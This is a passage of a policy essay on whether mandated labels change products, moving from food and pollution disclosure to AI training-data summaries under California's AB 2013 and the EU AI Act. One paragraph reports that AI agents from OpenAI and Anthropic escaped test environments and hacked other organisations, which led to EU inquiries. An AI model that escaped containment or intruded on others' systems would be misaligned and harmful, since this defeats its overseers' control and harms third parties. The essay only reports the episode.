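The amount of trans fat in food fell between 2005 and 2010, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, and more companies marketed their products as free of it. Blood levels of trans fat also fell among adults and young people between 1999 and 2010. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported a 58% drop among white adults between 2000 and 2009. The blood tests show that people were consuming less trans fat, but not how much of the drop came from reformulation.

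Companies also faced several pressures besides the label. In May 2003, two months before the FDA published its rule, a California lawyer sued Kraft to stop it selling Oreo biscuits to children. He soon dropped the case, but it had already made trans fat national news. In 2005, McDonald's agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle lawsuits over its delay in making a promised change of frying oil. Denmark had capped trans fat in 2003, so any multinational that sold there already needed recipes without it. New York City began to restrict it in restaurants in 2007. Restaurant food carries no Nutrition Facts panel, but it affects blood levels of trans fat as much as packaged food does.

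The label probably caused a good part of the fall in trans fat in packaged food, because companies didn't want to show a high figure and could advertise a zero. These studies can't show how much of the fall was due to the label. The label also didn't remove all trans fat from food. In 2015 the FDA decided that partly hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe, and set a deadline for companies to stop using them.

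A better test would be whether many products ended up just below the half-gram line. If they did, the labelling rule would be the likely cause, because lawsuits and bad publicity give a company reason to remove trans fat but no particular reason to stop at 0.4 grams. Researchers have run this kind of test on Chile's warning labels.

### Chile's octagons

Barahona and colleagues used sales records from Walmart's Chilean stores, which make more than 40% of the country's supermarket sales, and the nutrition tables of 94 cereals from before and after the law. In 2016, 55 cereals exceeded the limit of 350 calories per 100 grams. By 2018, 13 of them no longer exceeded it, and eight of those were right at the limit. Of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit of 22.5 grams, nine came under it. Six of those ended up between 20 and 22.5 grams, where a company responding to a general worry about sugar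 would have no reason to stop.

The average sugar content of cereals fell by 11.5% and the average calorie content by 2.8%. The researchers weighted each cereal by its sales before the law, so shoppers who later switched brands cannot have caused these falls. Barahona, Otero and Otero's *Supplement to “Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies”* (2023) reports that companies discontinued none of the cereals in the sample, so changes in the range on sale don't explain the falls either. Package sizes did not change significantly. Chile sets its limits per 100 grams, so a company can't avoid an octagonal warning label by selling a smaller box.

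To separate reformulation from shoppers' choices, the researchers built a model of the cereal market. The shoppers in it care about price, taste and health. They don't know exactly how much sugar or how many calories a cereal contains, so they guess, and they revise the guess when they see an octagon or see that there isn't one. Companies choose the prices and recipes that earn them the most, and healthier recipes cost more to make. The researchers fitted the model to real sales and then ran it with some of the companies' responses switched off:

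- With octagons on the packets but prices and recipes fixed, people's sugar intake from cereal fell by 6.8% and their calorie intake by 0.6%. The average shopper's gain was worth $0.27 a year.
- When companies could also change their prices, the gain fell slightly, to $0.25.
- When they could change their recipes as well, it rose to $0.46.

Reformulation therefore accounts for $0.21 of the $0.46, or a little under half. The amounts are small because the average customer spent only about $25 a year on cereal. The result assumes that the new recipes taste the same as the old ones. On average, reformulating a cereal to get under a limit raised its production cost by 4.4% of the average cereal price.

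In the model, reformulation can also make a label less useful to shoppers. Nearly all the health benefit of the new recipes comes from fewer calories, and none comes from less sugar. Once several cereals contain just under the sugar limit, a shopper who avoids octagons may pick one with 22 grams of sugar, although cereals without octagons used to contain less on average. In the model, this cancels out the benefit of the lower-sugar recipes.

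For this reason, a limit that suits shoppers may not be best for changing recipes. In a simpler, sugar-only version of the model, shoppers gain most from the information alone if the limit is 16.5 grams. When companies can reformulate, the best limit is 8.5 grams, and shoppers gain 20% more than they would at 16.5. The AI disclosure laws have no equivalent of either limit. The closest is the EU's list of the top 10% of scraped domains, which omits websites from which the developer took relatively little.

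### Foods that changed and foods that didn't

*Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) extended the work from cereal to all the food that Walmart sells in Chile. After the law, regular customers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories for each dollar they spent. The researchers then recalculated the purchases as if every product still had its 2016 recipe. Suppose a family keeps buying the same yogurt while the maker cuts its sugar from 14 grams to 9. The recalculated figure doesn't change, so the whole improvement counts as reformulation. If the family instead switches to a rival yogurt that always had 9 grams, both the actual and recalculated figures fall, and the improvement counts as the family's choice. Both reformulation and customers' choices contributed to the overall drop in sugar and calories.

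Companies changed some foods much more than others. Nearly all the yogurts that had exceeded the sugar limit came under it, but only about 5% of the cookies did. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener and keep roughly the same taste. In a cookie, sugar also provides bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. Companies were also more likely to change products that were already close to the limit. Coca-Cola reformulated regular Fanta and Sprite in 2017 to remove their sugar octagons, but companies left some soft drinks unchanged, probably because those drinks already had sugar-free versions.

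Chile's later, stricter limits led companies to make further cuts. By 2021 they had brought many products just below the new limits, though most of the solid foods among these were yogurts. Companies usually improved several nutrients at once rather than replacing one problem on the label with another. Roberto, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling on Consumer Behavior and Product Reformulation*, support compulsory labels but acknowledge that the labels mostly move people to healthier versions of ultra-processed food, not necessarily to whole foods.

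Other studies of Chile also found that food products changed after its labeling law. *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* (Reyes, Taillie and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% within about eight months of the law's start. *Changes in Nutrient Declaration after the Food Labeling and Advertising Law* (Quintiliano Scarpelli, Pinheiro Fernandes and colleagues, 2020) found that between 2013 and 2019, sugar fell more than other nutrients, while saturated fat changed little and pastries and desserts hardly changed at all.

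The Chilean results should be read with caution for two reasons. First, researchers took the figures for packaged food from the packets, and Quintiliano Scarpelli and colleagues put compliance with Chile's food labelling rules at only 70% to 80%. Some cereals labelled as having 22 grams of sugar may contain more, in which case part of the apparent reformulation is a change to the label and not to the food.

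The second is that the law's school and advertising bans also gave companies a reason to stay under the limits. The maker of a chocolate cereal might cut the sugar mainly so it can keep using its cartoon character in television ads. The cluster of products just under each limit shows that companies responded to the law, but not whether they responded to the label or to the bans. AI disclosure laws have no such bans attached, so Chile's results probably overstate what a label could do alone.

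### When labelled food got worse

Christine Moorman, Rosellina Ferraro and Joel Huber reported a very different result in *Unintended Nutrition Consequences* (2012), a study of American brands after the 1990 Nutrition Labeling and Education Act. They compared food that had to carry the new panel with food that the Act did not cover. The nutritional quality of the labelled brands fell relative to the others, and their taste improved. This is probably because many shoppers expect healthy food to taste worse, so a company may win more customers with a tastier product than with a healthier one. The finding was surprising enough that the journal printed responses to it in *Commentaries and Reply to “Unintended Nutrition Consequences”* (2012).

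Label design and taste help reconcile Moorman and colleagues' result with the other evidence. The 1990 panel listed numbers without a warning, and labels of that kind had no effect on recipes in Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan's review. The trans fat line was also just a number, but companies could get it to zero and advertise that. Companies could also replace partly hydrogenated oil, or the sugar in yogurt, without most customers noticing a difference in taste. Customers often notice immediately when a ready meal has less fat or salt.

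How well an AI model works is the equivalent of taste in food. A disclosure rule might lead a developer to remove personal information from its training data if doing so doesn't make the model worse. But a developer that would have to give up a large collection of books that improves the model's writing faces the same choice as the food companies that Moorman and colleagues studied, and may well decide that users care more about the writing than about the label.

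### Companies need to expect a reaction

Reformulation can help people who ignore labels, but it usually happens because a company expects other people to read them. Chilean companies learned the first limits a year before they took effect, so they could decide which recipes to change based on how they expected shoppers to react. Sales of cereals with octagonal warning labels fell by about a quarter relative to unlabeled cereals, and the drop lasted. In the model, some companies lost more than 20% of their cereal profits.

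A company that overestimates how strongly shoppers will react to a label may improve its product, but it is unlikely to keep paying for improvements once it learns that shoppers don't mind. For example, if a restaurant chain's orders barely change after calorie counts appear on its menus, the chain has little reason to worry about how customers will react to later counts.

Successful reformulation also makes the shoppers' influence hard to see. If a company changes a cereal in time to avoid an octagonal warning label, it keeps the customers who would have left, so its sales records don't show their influence. A researcher who finds few people switching might conclude that the label failed, even though the company changed the recipe because it expected shoppers to switch.

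For AI developers, that threat is currently weak. A developer that expects no customers to read its training-data summary has no reason to change the data to protect sales. It may still learn something by compiling the summary, and it may change the data if it expects a newspaper's lawyers to read the summary.

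## The view that labels work through regulators, courts and business buyers

People who hold this view think a label needs only a few expert readers, provided those readers can cost the developer money, and that the rest of the public then benefits without reading it. A newspaper's lawyers, for example, will read a training-data summary more closely than someone signing up for a chatbot, and they can do more about what they find. A regulator can fine the developer, a novelist can sue, a hospital can buy from another company, and a journalist can publish an embarrassing story.

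Pressure from regulators, courts and business buyers avoids several weaknesses of the user-choice view. Oakland Privacy feared that only a highly trained engineer could use some AB 2013 documents, but regulators and large buyers employ such engineers. They are also willing to look for a document on a page that few users visit. When careless training harms a novelist rather than the user, the novelist can read the summary and act on it. But this pressure changes the model only if the label contains something these readers can use and the developer finds it cheaper to change the model than the wording.

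### Pollution, mines and carbon

In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law that made factories report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The law set no new limits on releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which first appeared in June 1989.

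Journalists and investors reacted quickly. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied 436 listed companies with factories in the first inventory. On the day it came out, the companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value beyond what general market movements would explain. Reporters were also more likely to write about the heavier polluters. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

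Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade, but the figures were mostly the factories' own estimates. A factory has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a set amount a year (10,000 pounds for some uses). A factory that goes from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 can stop reporting, and its remaining releases drop out of the totals. Lori Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. The monitors did not always show the declines that factories had reported, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid had odd digit patterns that suggested inaccurate reporting. Factories probably did pollute less, though by less than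 the inventory suggests, and some of that reduction may be due to Congress tightening the Clean Air Act in 1990.

The evidence from mining is stronger. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already find these records on a government website, so the law only brought them to a new audience.

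*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. After the law, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Government inspectors issue the citations, so an owner can't reduce them by rewriting a report. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests the mines were putting more effort into safety. The researchers think pressure from the stock market is a likely reason for the change.

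Carbon reporting has had effects of a similar size. Since 2013, Britain has required its listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) found that these companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to other European companies, with no significant change in gross margins. The study used plant records from the EU's carbon market that independent verifiers check, so a change in reporting is unlikely to explain the result. It is less clear who pressured the companies.

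Since 2010 the US EPA has collected and published emissions from sites that release more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang (2021) found that power plants covered by the program cut their emission rates by 7%. Plants owned by listed companies cut theirs by more, which again suggests that pressure from investors played a part. But companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted some emissions to the plants that didn't report.

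The mining and British carbon results are the most convincing because inspectors and verifiers kept their own records. Nobody keeps an independent record of what goes into a training run, so a training-data summary is more like a factory's estimate of its own releases where nobody monitors the air. Investors can also compare companies by pounds of lead or tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they can hardly compare them by a phrase like "publicly available web data".

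### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has begun to act as an expert reader. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named the companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

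Most of the questions were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wrote to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. Officials could therefore send a formal request because a summary was missing, without finding fault with the training data or even knowing what was in it.

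This is a direct effect of the disclosure rule, but a developer can satisfy much of such a request by filling in the form. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises developers to keep their documents, including the summary, complete, current and consistent with each other. The advice is sensible, but developers can follow it without changing their datasets.

The Commission sent some developers of the most advanced models separate questions about safety. According to Euractiv, it asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. These questions are about what developers do, so a developer with weak security needs to fix its security as well as its paperwork.

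The Commission then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. It did so because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in a second round in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. Both companies had replied by 24 November. The Commission declined to publish the number of incidents, according to the Taiwanese report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

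*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission has not found OpenAI or Anthropic in breach. If the companies changed their practices after the summer, the hacking incidents are a much more likely cause than anything on a label. The documents the companies volunteered gave officials something to read and find inadequate, though officials would probably have asked questions anyway.

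The Commission can fine a developer that gives false, incomplete or misleading answers to its questions (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before it orders a developer to reduce a risk, it normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, and it can then make those commitments binding. A disclosure could therefore lead to a change in training. For example, the Commission might ask questions about a thin summary, the answers might reveal that the developer barely filters its data, and the developer might commit to filtering the next model's data properly.

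No such case is public yet, and the AI Office has limited means of checking what developers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups told EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Insiders may be a better source than inspections. Shen and colleagues point out that the push to check a data disclosure may have to come from people such as data workers and vendors, who know when it is wrong. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

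### Business and government buyers

A bank that builds a product on another company's model has more reason than a consumer to ask how the developer made the model. The bank may spend millions of dollars, and its own regulator may hold it responsible if the product fails. It also has lawyers and engineers to read the answer. The AI Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models technical information that the public doesn't see, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) advises purchasing teams to confirm what they receive.

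There is some evidence that business buyers encourage openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, and the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. One would expect this ranking if business customers insist on documentation.

Causation could also run the other way, with developers that are open for their own reasons finding it easier to win cautious corporate customers. Less famous developers may also use openness to stand out. AI21 Labs and Amazon were among the three lowest scorers in the first index, in 2023, although Wan and colleagues class both as focused on business customers in 2025. Amazon was still only in the middle group in 2025. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much priority each company gives transparency, not to industry-wide pressures.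 The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that a developer trained on better data. It would help to know whether developers disclose more after they win large corporate customers, and what those customers ask for in their contracts.

Adobe's image generator, Firefly, is a clearer case of buyers influencing the data itself. When Adobe launched Firefly in 2023, it told businesses that they could use the results commercially without fear of a copyright claim, because the training images were licensed or in the public domain. An advertising agency has an obvious reason to pay for that, so no disclosure law was necessary. But in 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, which customers could not have discovered by looking at Firefly's pictures. Some of those training images came from Midjourney, a rival that artists were suing over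 its training data.

Many other suppliers, including Microsoft and Google, promise to cover business customers' copyright costs if the customers meet certain conditions. The promise reassures buyers, so they have less reason to ask about the data, even though they have learned nothing about it. The supplier still has a reason to be careful because it may have to pay those costs, but that pressure comes from the courts, and buyers no longer add much to it.

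Governments can require documentation from their suppliers, and the US government has started to. In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which told federal agencies buying large language models to obtain an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and model cards or similar descriptions of the system or its data, among other documents. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum carries out an executive order against "woke AI", so its main purpose is to help agencies judge whether a model is politically neutral. The order also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. A developer that wants federal contracts may therefore train its model to answer political questions differently, but it has little reason to change how it collects or filters its pretraining data.

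### How the Bartz settlement arose

The largest known payment over AI training data came from a lawsuit against Anthropic. In August 2024, three authors led by the novelist Andrea Bartz sued the company in a federal court in California for copying their books. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU's summary requirement applied yet, but the plaintiffs had a voluntary disclosure to use. Anthropic had acknowledged using the Pile, a public collection of training text whose creators had documented that it included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books.

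The lawsuit then moved to discovery, the stage of an American case in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery revealed far more than the Pile's documentation had. Judge William Alsup wrote in his June 2025 ruling that Anthropic had also downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, two pirate collections.

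Alsup ruled that training a model on books and scanning print books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission or payment. He ruled that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not fair use. In July he allowed the owners of books in the two pirate collections to sue as a group, but not the owners of books in Books3. Damages for deliberate infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so with about 480,000 eligible works Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. In September it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files.

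A disclosure therefore helped start the case, but the settlement was over the collections revealed in discovery. AB 2013 probably wouldn't have exposed them. It requires a developer to say whether it bought or licensed its data, and a developer that used free web pages would give the same answer as one that used pirated books.

Fear of copyright claims changed Anthropic's methods before the authors sued. Alsup's ruling quotes internal evidence that the company became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". Early in 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and it spent many millions of dollars on print books to scan. This change in data curation is good evidence that outside pressure can affect training data, though the pressure came from copyright law and no label was involved.

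A public summary could matter more in Europe, because courts there generally give claimants much less access to the other side's documents. This causes problems for copyright holders such as Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher that sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice several questions about copyright. In November 2026 the Court of Justice's adviser on the case called the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

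A list of scraped domains is the kind of evidence that was missing. It might not have changed the outcome on these questions, because Szpunar also concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' special right covers. A small publisher might also not have been in the top 10% of domains. But a larger newspaper that found its domain on such a list could at least show a court that its complaint was not hypothetical.

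### Cleaner data or vaguer summaries

The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason both to use cleaner data and to disclose less. Suppose a developer could replace its pirated books with licensed ones for $150 million, and that losing a lawsuit brought by the pirated books' authors would cost it $500 million. If a detailed summary of its training data would give the authors a 60% chance of winning, keeping the pirated books costs the developer $300 million on average, so it buys the licences. Suppose instead that the law lets it write only "publicly available text", and that this cuts the authors' chance to 20%. Keeping the pirated books then costs $100 million on average, so the developer keeps them and writes the vague summary.

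Meta's papers on its Llama models are consistent with the second response. The paper on the first Llama, from February 2023, listed Books3 among the training data, and authors who sued Meta that July cited this in their complaint. Less than two weeks after they sued, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Given the short gap, this lawsuit is unlikely to have caused the change by itself, but other authors and artists were already suing AI developers, and competition is another possible reason. Wan and colleagues found that training data was still among the subjects on which developers disclosed least in 2025.

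The outcome depends on how vague the law allows developers to be. A developer can answer many of AB 2013's questions in general terms, so lawsuits are likely to make its answers vaguer. The EU's list of web domains leaves less room for vagueness, because a developer must either name a domain or omit it and risk a fine. A developer that fears a lawsuit from a newspaper therefore has more reason to license the newspaper's articles or stop collecting them. It may also collect little enough from each site to keep the site off the list.

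### Safe harbours and confidential reports

Supporters of disclosure can reply that the law could reduce the financial risk of being honest. One way is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some penalties if it meets certain conditions. Under a policy the EPA has had since 1995, a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. A similar rule for AI might limit damages for developers that publish a full account of their data, while still making them pay a normal licence fee.

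A badly designed safe harbour would get developers to disclose their data but weaken their incentive to clean it up. In the example above, suppose the law cut damages by three-quarters for developers that disclose everything. Disclosing the pirated books would then cost $75 million on average, less than the $100 million cost of staying vague, so the developer would disclose them. But $75 million is also less than the $150 million cost of the licences, so the developer would keep using pirated books. Protecting only models that are already on the market would avoid this problem, provided developers didn't expect another amnesty later. The EPA's condition that the company must correct the violation serves the same purpose.

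The other way is to report in confidence to a regulator. The AI Act already requires developers to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. A developer can tell the AI Office exactly which books it used without telling authors and competitors, so it has less reason to be vague. The risk of a fine for misleading answers also encourages it to be accurate.

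However, confidential reports would be of little use to the authors. The AI Office supervises developers' duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary, and the European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that this "should support compliance with EU copyright law". But an author who wants compensation still has to go to court, and would need the evidence the AI Office is keeping secret. Shen and colleagues describe a form of access between confidential reporting and publication, in which someone submits a document and learns only whether it is in the training data. An author could check for her own book without seeing the rest of the collection, although a developer with pirated books would resist this for the same reason it resists publishing a list.

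Confidentiality also keeps information from investors, journalists and business buyers, and the mining study suggests that this could be a serious loss. Government inspectors already had the mines' safety records, but the mines became safer after the owners had to disclose those records to investors.

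## The view that labels change documents more than training

A developer can obey a disclosure law without changing how it trains models. Sceptics expect most developers to post a general description of the data they already use and train the next model as they trained the last. If they are right, regulators, investors and newspapers' lawyers won't be able to put much pressure on developers either, because the descriptions will contain so little detail.

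In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that mandated disclosure rarely works in any field where lawmakers use it, from mortgages to medical consent. One reason is that a disclosure law depends on five steps: lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to report them properly, and readers have to notice them, understand them and act on them. If each step has a 70% chance of going well, all five go well only about 17% of the time.

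The other reason is the number of disclosures. One short form may be easy to read, but people receive many. Shen and colleagues, who apply this criticism to AI, mention 50 forms for federal home loans in the US. Ben-Shahar and Schneider therefore doubt that better design can make most of these laws work. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were less pessimistic in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which covers 18 disclosure policies. They found plenty of loopholes and poor information, but thought a disclosure could work if it changed what its readers did and companies then responded.

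The argument about overloaded readers applies mainly to the public. American mines became safer once investors could read their safety records, but government inspectors wrote the citations in those records, and training-data summaries contain nothing comparable.

### Three gaps

Shen and colleagues support more openness about training data, so their criticism of the current laws is more convincing. They describe three gaps, and a law has to close all three before it can change how developers train models.

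They use "specification gap" to mean the gap between a law's goal and the facts it requires developers to disclose. One goal of AB 2013's supporters was to reduce bias. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model used in hiring learned from very few job histories of older women. To find out, she would need all of the training data or a large random sample of it. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the sources, the types of data and a rough count, so a developer could answer all twelve questions truthfully without helping her find out. Even the full dataset wouldn't show whether the model is fair, because developers can give rare examples extra weight during training. A model can be fair or unfair whether or not its training data is representative. Testing the model's decisions would probably tell her more than any description of its data.

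There is an enforcement gap because developers must publish more than anyone checks. If a developer writes that it removed most personal information from its data, an outsider can't confirm this from the finished model, which may never repeat the details it learned. Language models also sometimes reproduce a passage word for word that was never in their training data, by piecing it together from fragments, so a suspicious answer from a chatbot is weak evidence that the developer's statement is false.

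AB 2013 names no agency to check the disclosures. Private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but they must show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, which is much harder than showing that it copied their work. If they win, they can get a court order or their money back, but no penalty. Even in court, where plaintiffs have far more power to demand information, a list of training data can be hard to believe. In a copyright case this year, Meta named nine magazine issues spanning 17 years, and the judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

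The penalties also encourage developers to disclose little. If the state counted a poor summary as 100 violations, at up to $2,500 each, the developer would owe at most $250,000. Damages for deliberately infringing the copyright of two books can reach $300,000. A developer with thousands of pirated books would therefore much rather be fined for a vague summary than give the books' authors a precise one.

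The third gap, the impact gap, lies between publishing a fact and changing the practice it describes. A developer's data might include millions of forum posts with people's names and health problems. The developer could filter the posts, which takes engineering work and may make the model slightly worse, or leave them unfiltered and describe them as "publicly available online content". If readers cannot tell whether the posts were filtered, the disclosure rule gives the developer no reason to filter them.

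A labelling rule can even have the opposite of its intended effect. When US law made sesame a labelled allergen in 2023, some bakers added a little sesame to bread that had contained none, because declaring it was easier than guaranteeing its absence. Shen and colleagues use this case as a warning for AI. A developer that isn't sure whether its data contain copyrighted or personal material can write that the data may contain both. This statement is safe and almost certainly true, and it leaves the developer with no need to check.

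### The first California statements

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted statements by 1 January 2026, the day AB 2013 took effect, according to Mondaq. The statements differ in length and detail.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is short and covers the company's systems together. It lists public data, partner data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI gives the size as trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI also writes that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its datasets and that users can opt out of having their data used.

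Google's statement is about as brief but has a wider scope, covering its generative AI services from advertising and search to YouTube, the Pixel phone and the Gemini chatbot. Google is franker than OpenAI in acknowledging that its datasets may include material under copyright, trademark or patent, and that some include personal information. But the acknowledgment about copyright is like "may contain sesame" on a food label. A photographer who reads it learns only that Google may have used someone's copyrighted pictures, which the photographer could have guessed without it.

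Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three. Shen and colleagues credit it with trying to address every subject on the law's list and giving some information about how the company acquires and processes data. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the statement's style and formatting that a chatbot wrote it. This is hard to prove, and a chatbot can write an accurate document. But if he is right, it suggests that the company treated the statement as a routine form.

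Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to prompt a change in training. The early statements may also set the standard for other developers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thought many developers had been waiting to see what the leading companies would publish and would probably base their own documents on it. In *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), PYMNTS likewise expected compliance to consist of broad descriptions that follow the law's phrase "high-level summary". A smaller developer that gave more detail would now be telling its competitors and possible litigants more than OpenAI does, for no legal benefit.

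California had this problem before, when it required companies to publish figures on privacy requests but didn't set a standard format. Critics called the results "functionally useless".

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI filed its challenge to AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law came into force. In January it asked for an order suspending the law, and warned that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported. The company also doubts that the disclosures are of any value to consumers. On that point it agrees with the sceptics, although they would add that summaries as general as the ones posted so far can't be of much value to competitors either.

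Judge Jesus Bernal refused the order in March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, so California has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and requires no more than necessary. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use such information. His example was a person who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data, to judge whether the model is reliable enough for their purposes.

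OpenAI's statement wouldn't help that person, because public data, partner data and user data could each include medical records or none at all. Bernal seems to have seen this problem. He wrote that the case might still show that high-level summaries have limited use for important decisions, and that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

California defends the law against the trade secrets claim by saying that the descriptions can be general. According to Popular AI, it also argues that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. But the more general the descriptions are, the harder it is to argue that consumers need them. Bernal's March order is still the latest ruling, and he has paused his part of the case during xAI's appeal.

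The lawsuit is also slight evidence against the sceptics, because companies don't usually sue over a form that is easy to fill in. xAI has posted a statement about as general as OpenAI's, so it is probably worried about what the state could demand later. AB 2013's list of subjects is open-ended ("including but not limited to"), and xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what data to collect.

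### Grading the EU's summaries

The EU's template is a harder test of the sceptics' view, because it has set questions and the Commission can fine developers who answer them badly. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the published summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which splits the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives a contact address or names its crawler. Each check scores one, a half or nothing, and the important ones count for more. The averages produce two letter grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it).

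The researchers count optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who disclose more than they must, so a C does not mean that a developer broke the law. They also assess only the document, so a tidy summary could earn an A even if the dataset was badly chosen or the summary was false in ways nobody outside the company could detect.

In January 2026 the researchers found only five documents to assess, and they weren't sure Microsoft had intended one of them, a file published with its Phi-4 model, as a summary under the Act. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. On 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the Lab had assessed 39 summaries and that 20 were still missing. By early December, the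 Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the Lab had graded, and 46 models that in its view needed a summary and didn't have one.

The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but coverage didn't improve. In August the Lab had found summaries for 66% of the models it thought needed one, and in December for 63%. Those shares are rough, partly because the Lab announced in August that it would start counting closely related models separately, which raises the number of missing summaries. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing, and it tends to publish one document for a whole family of models, so part of the gap may be a disagreement about how many documents the law requires. Summaries are also hard to find, and the Lab came across some almost by accident.

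| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
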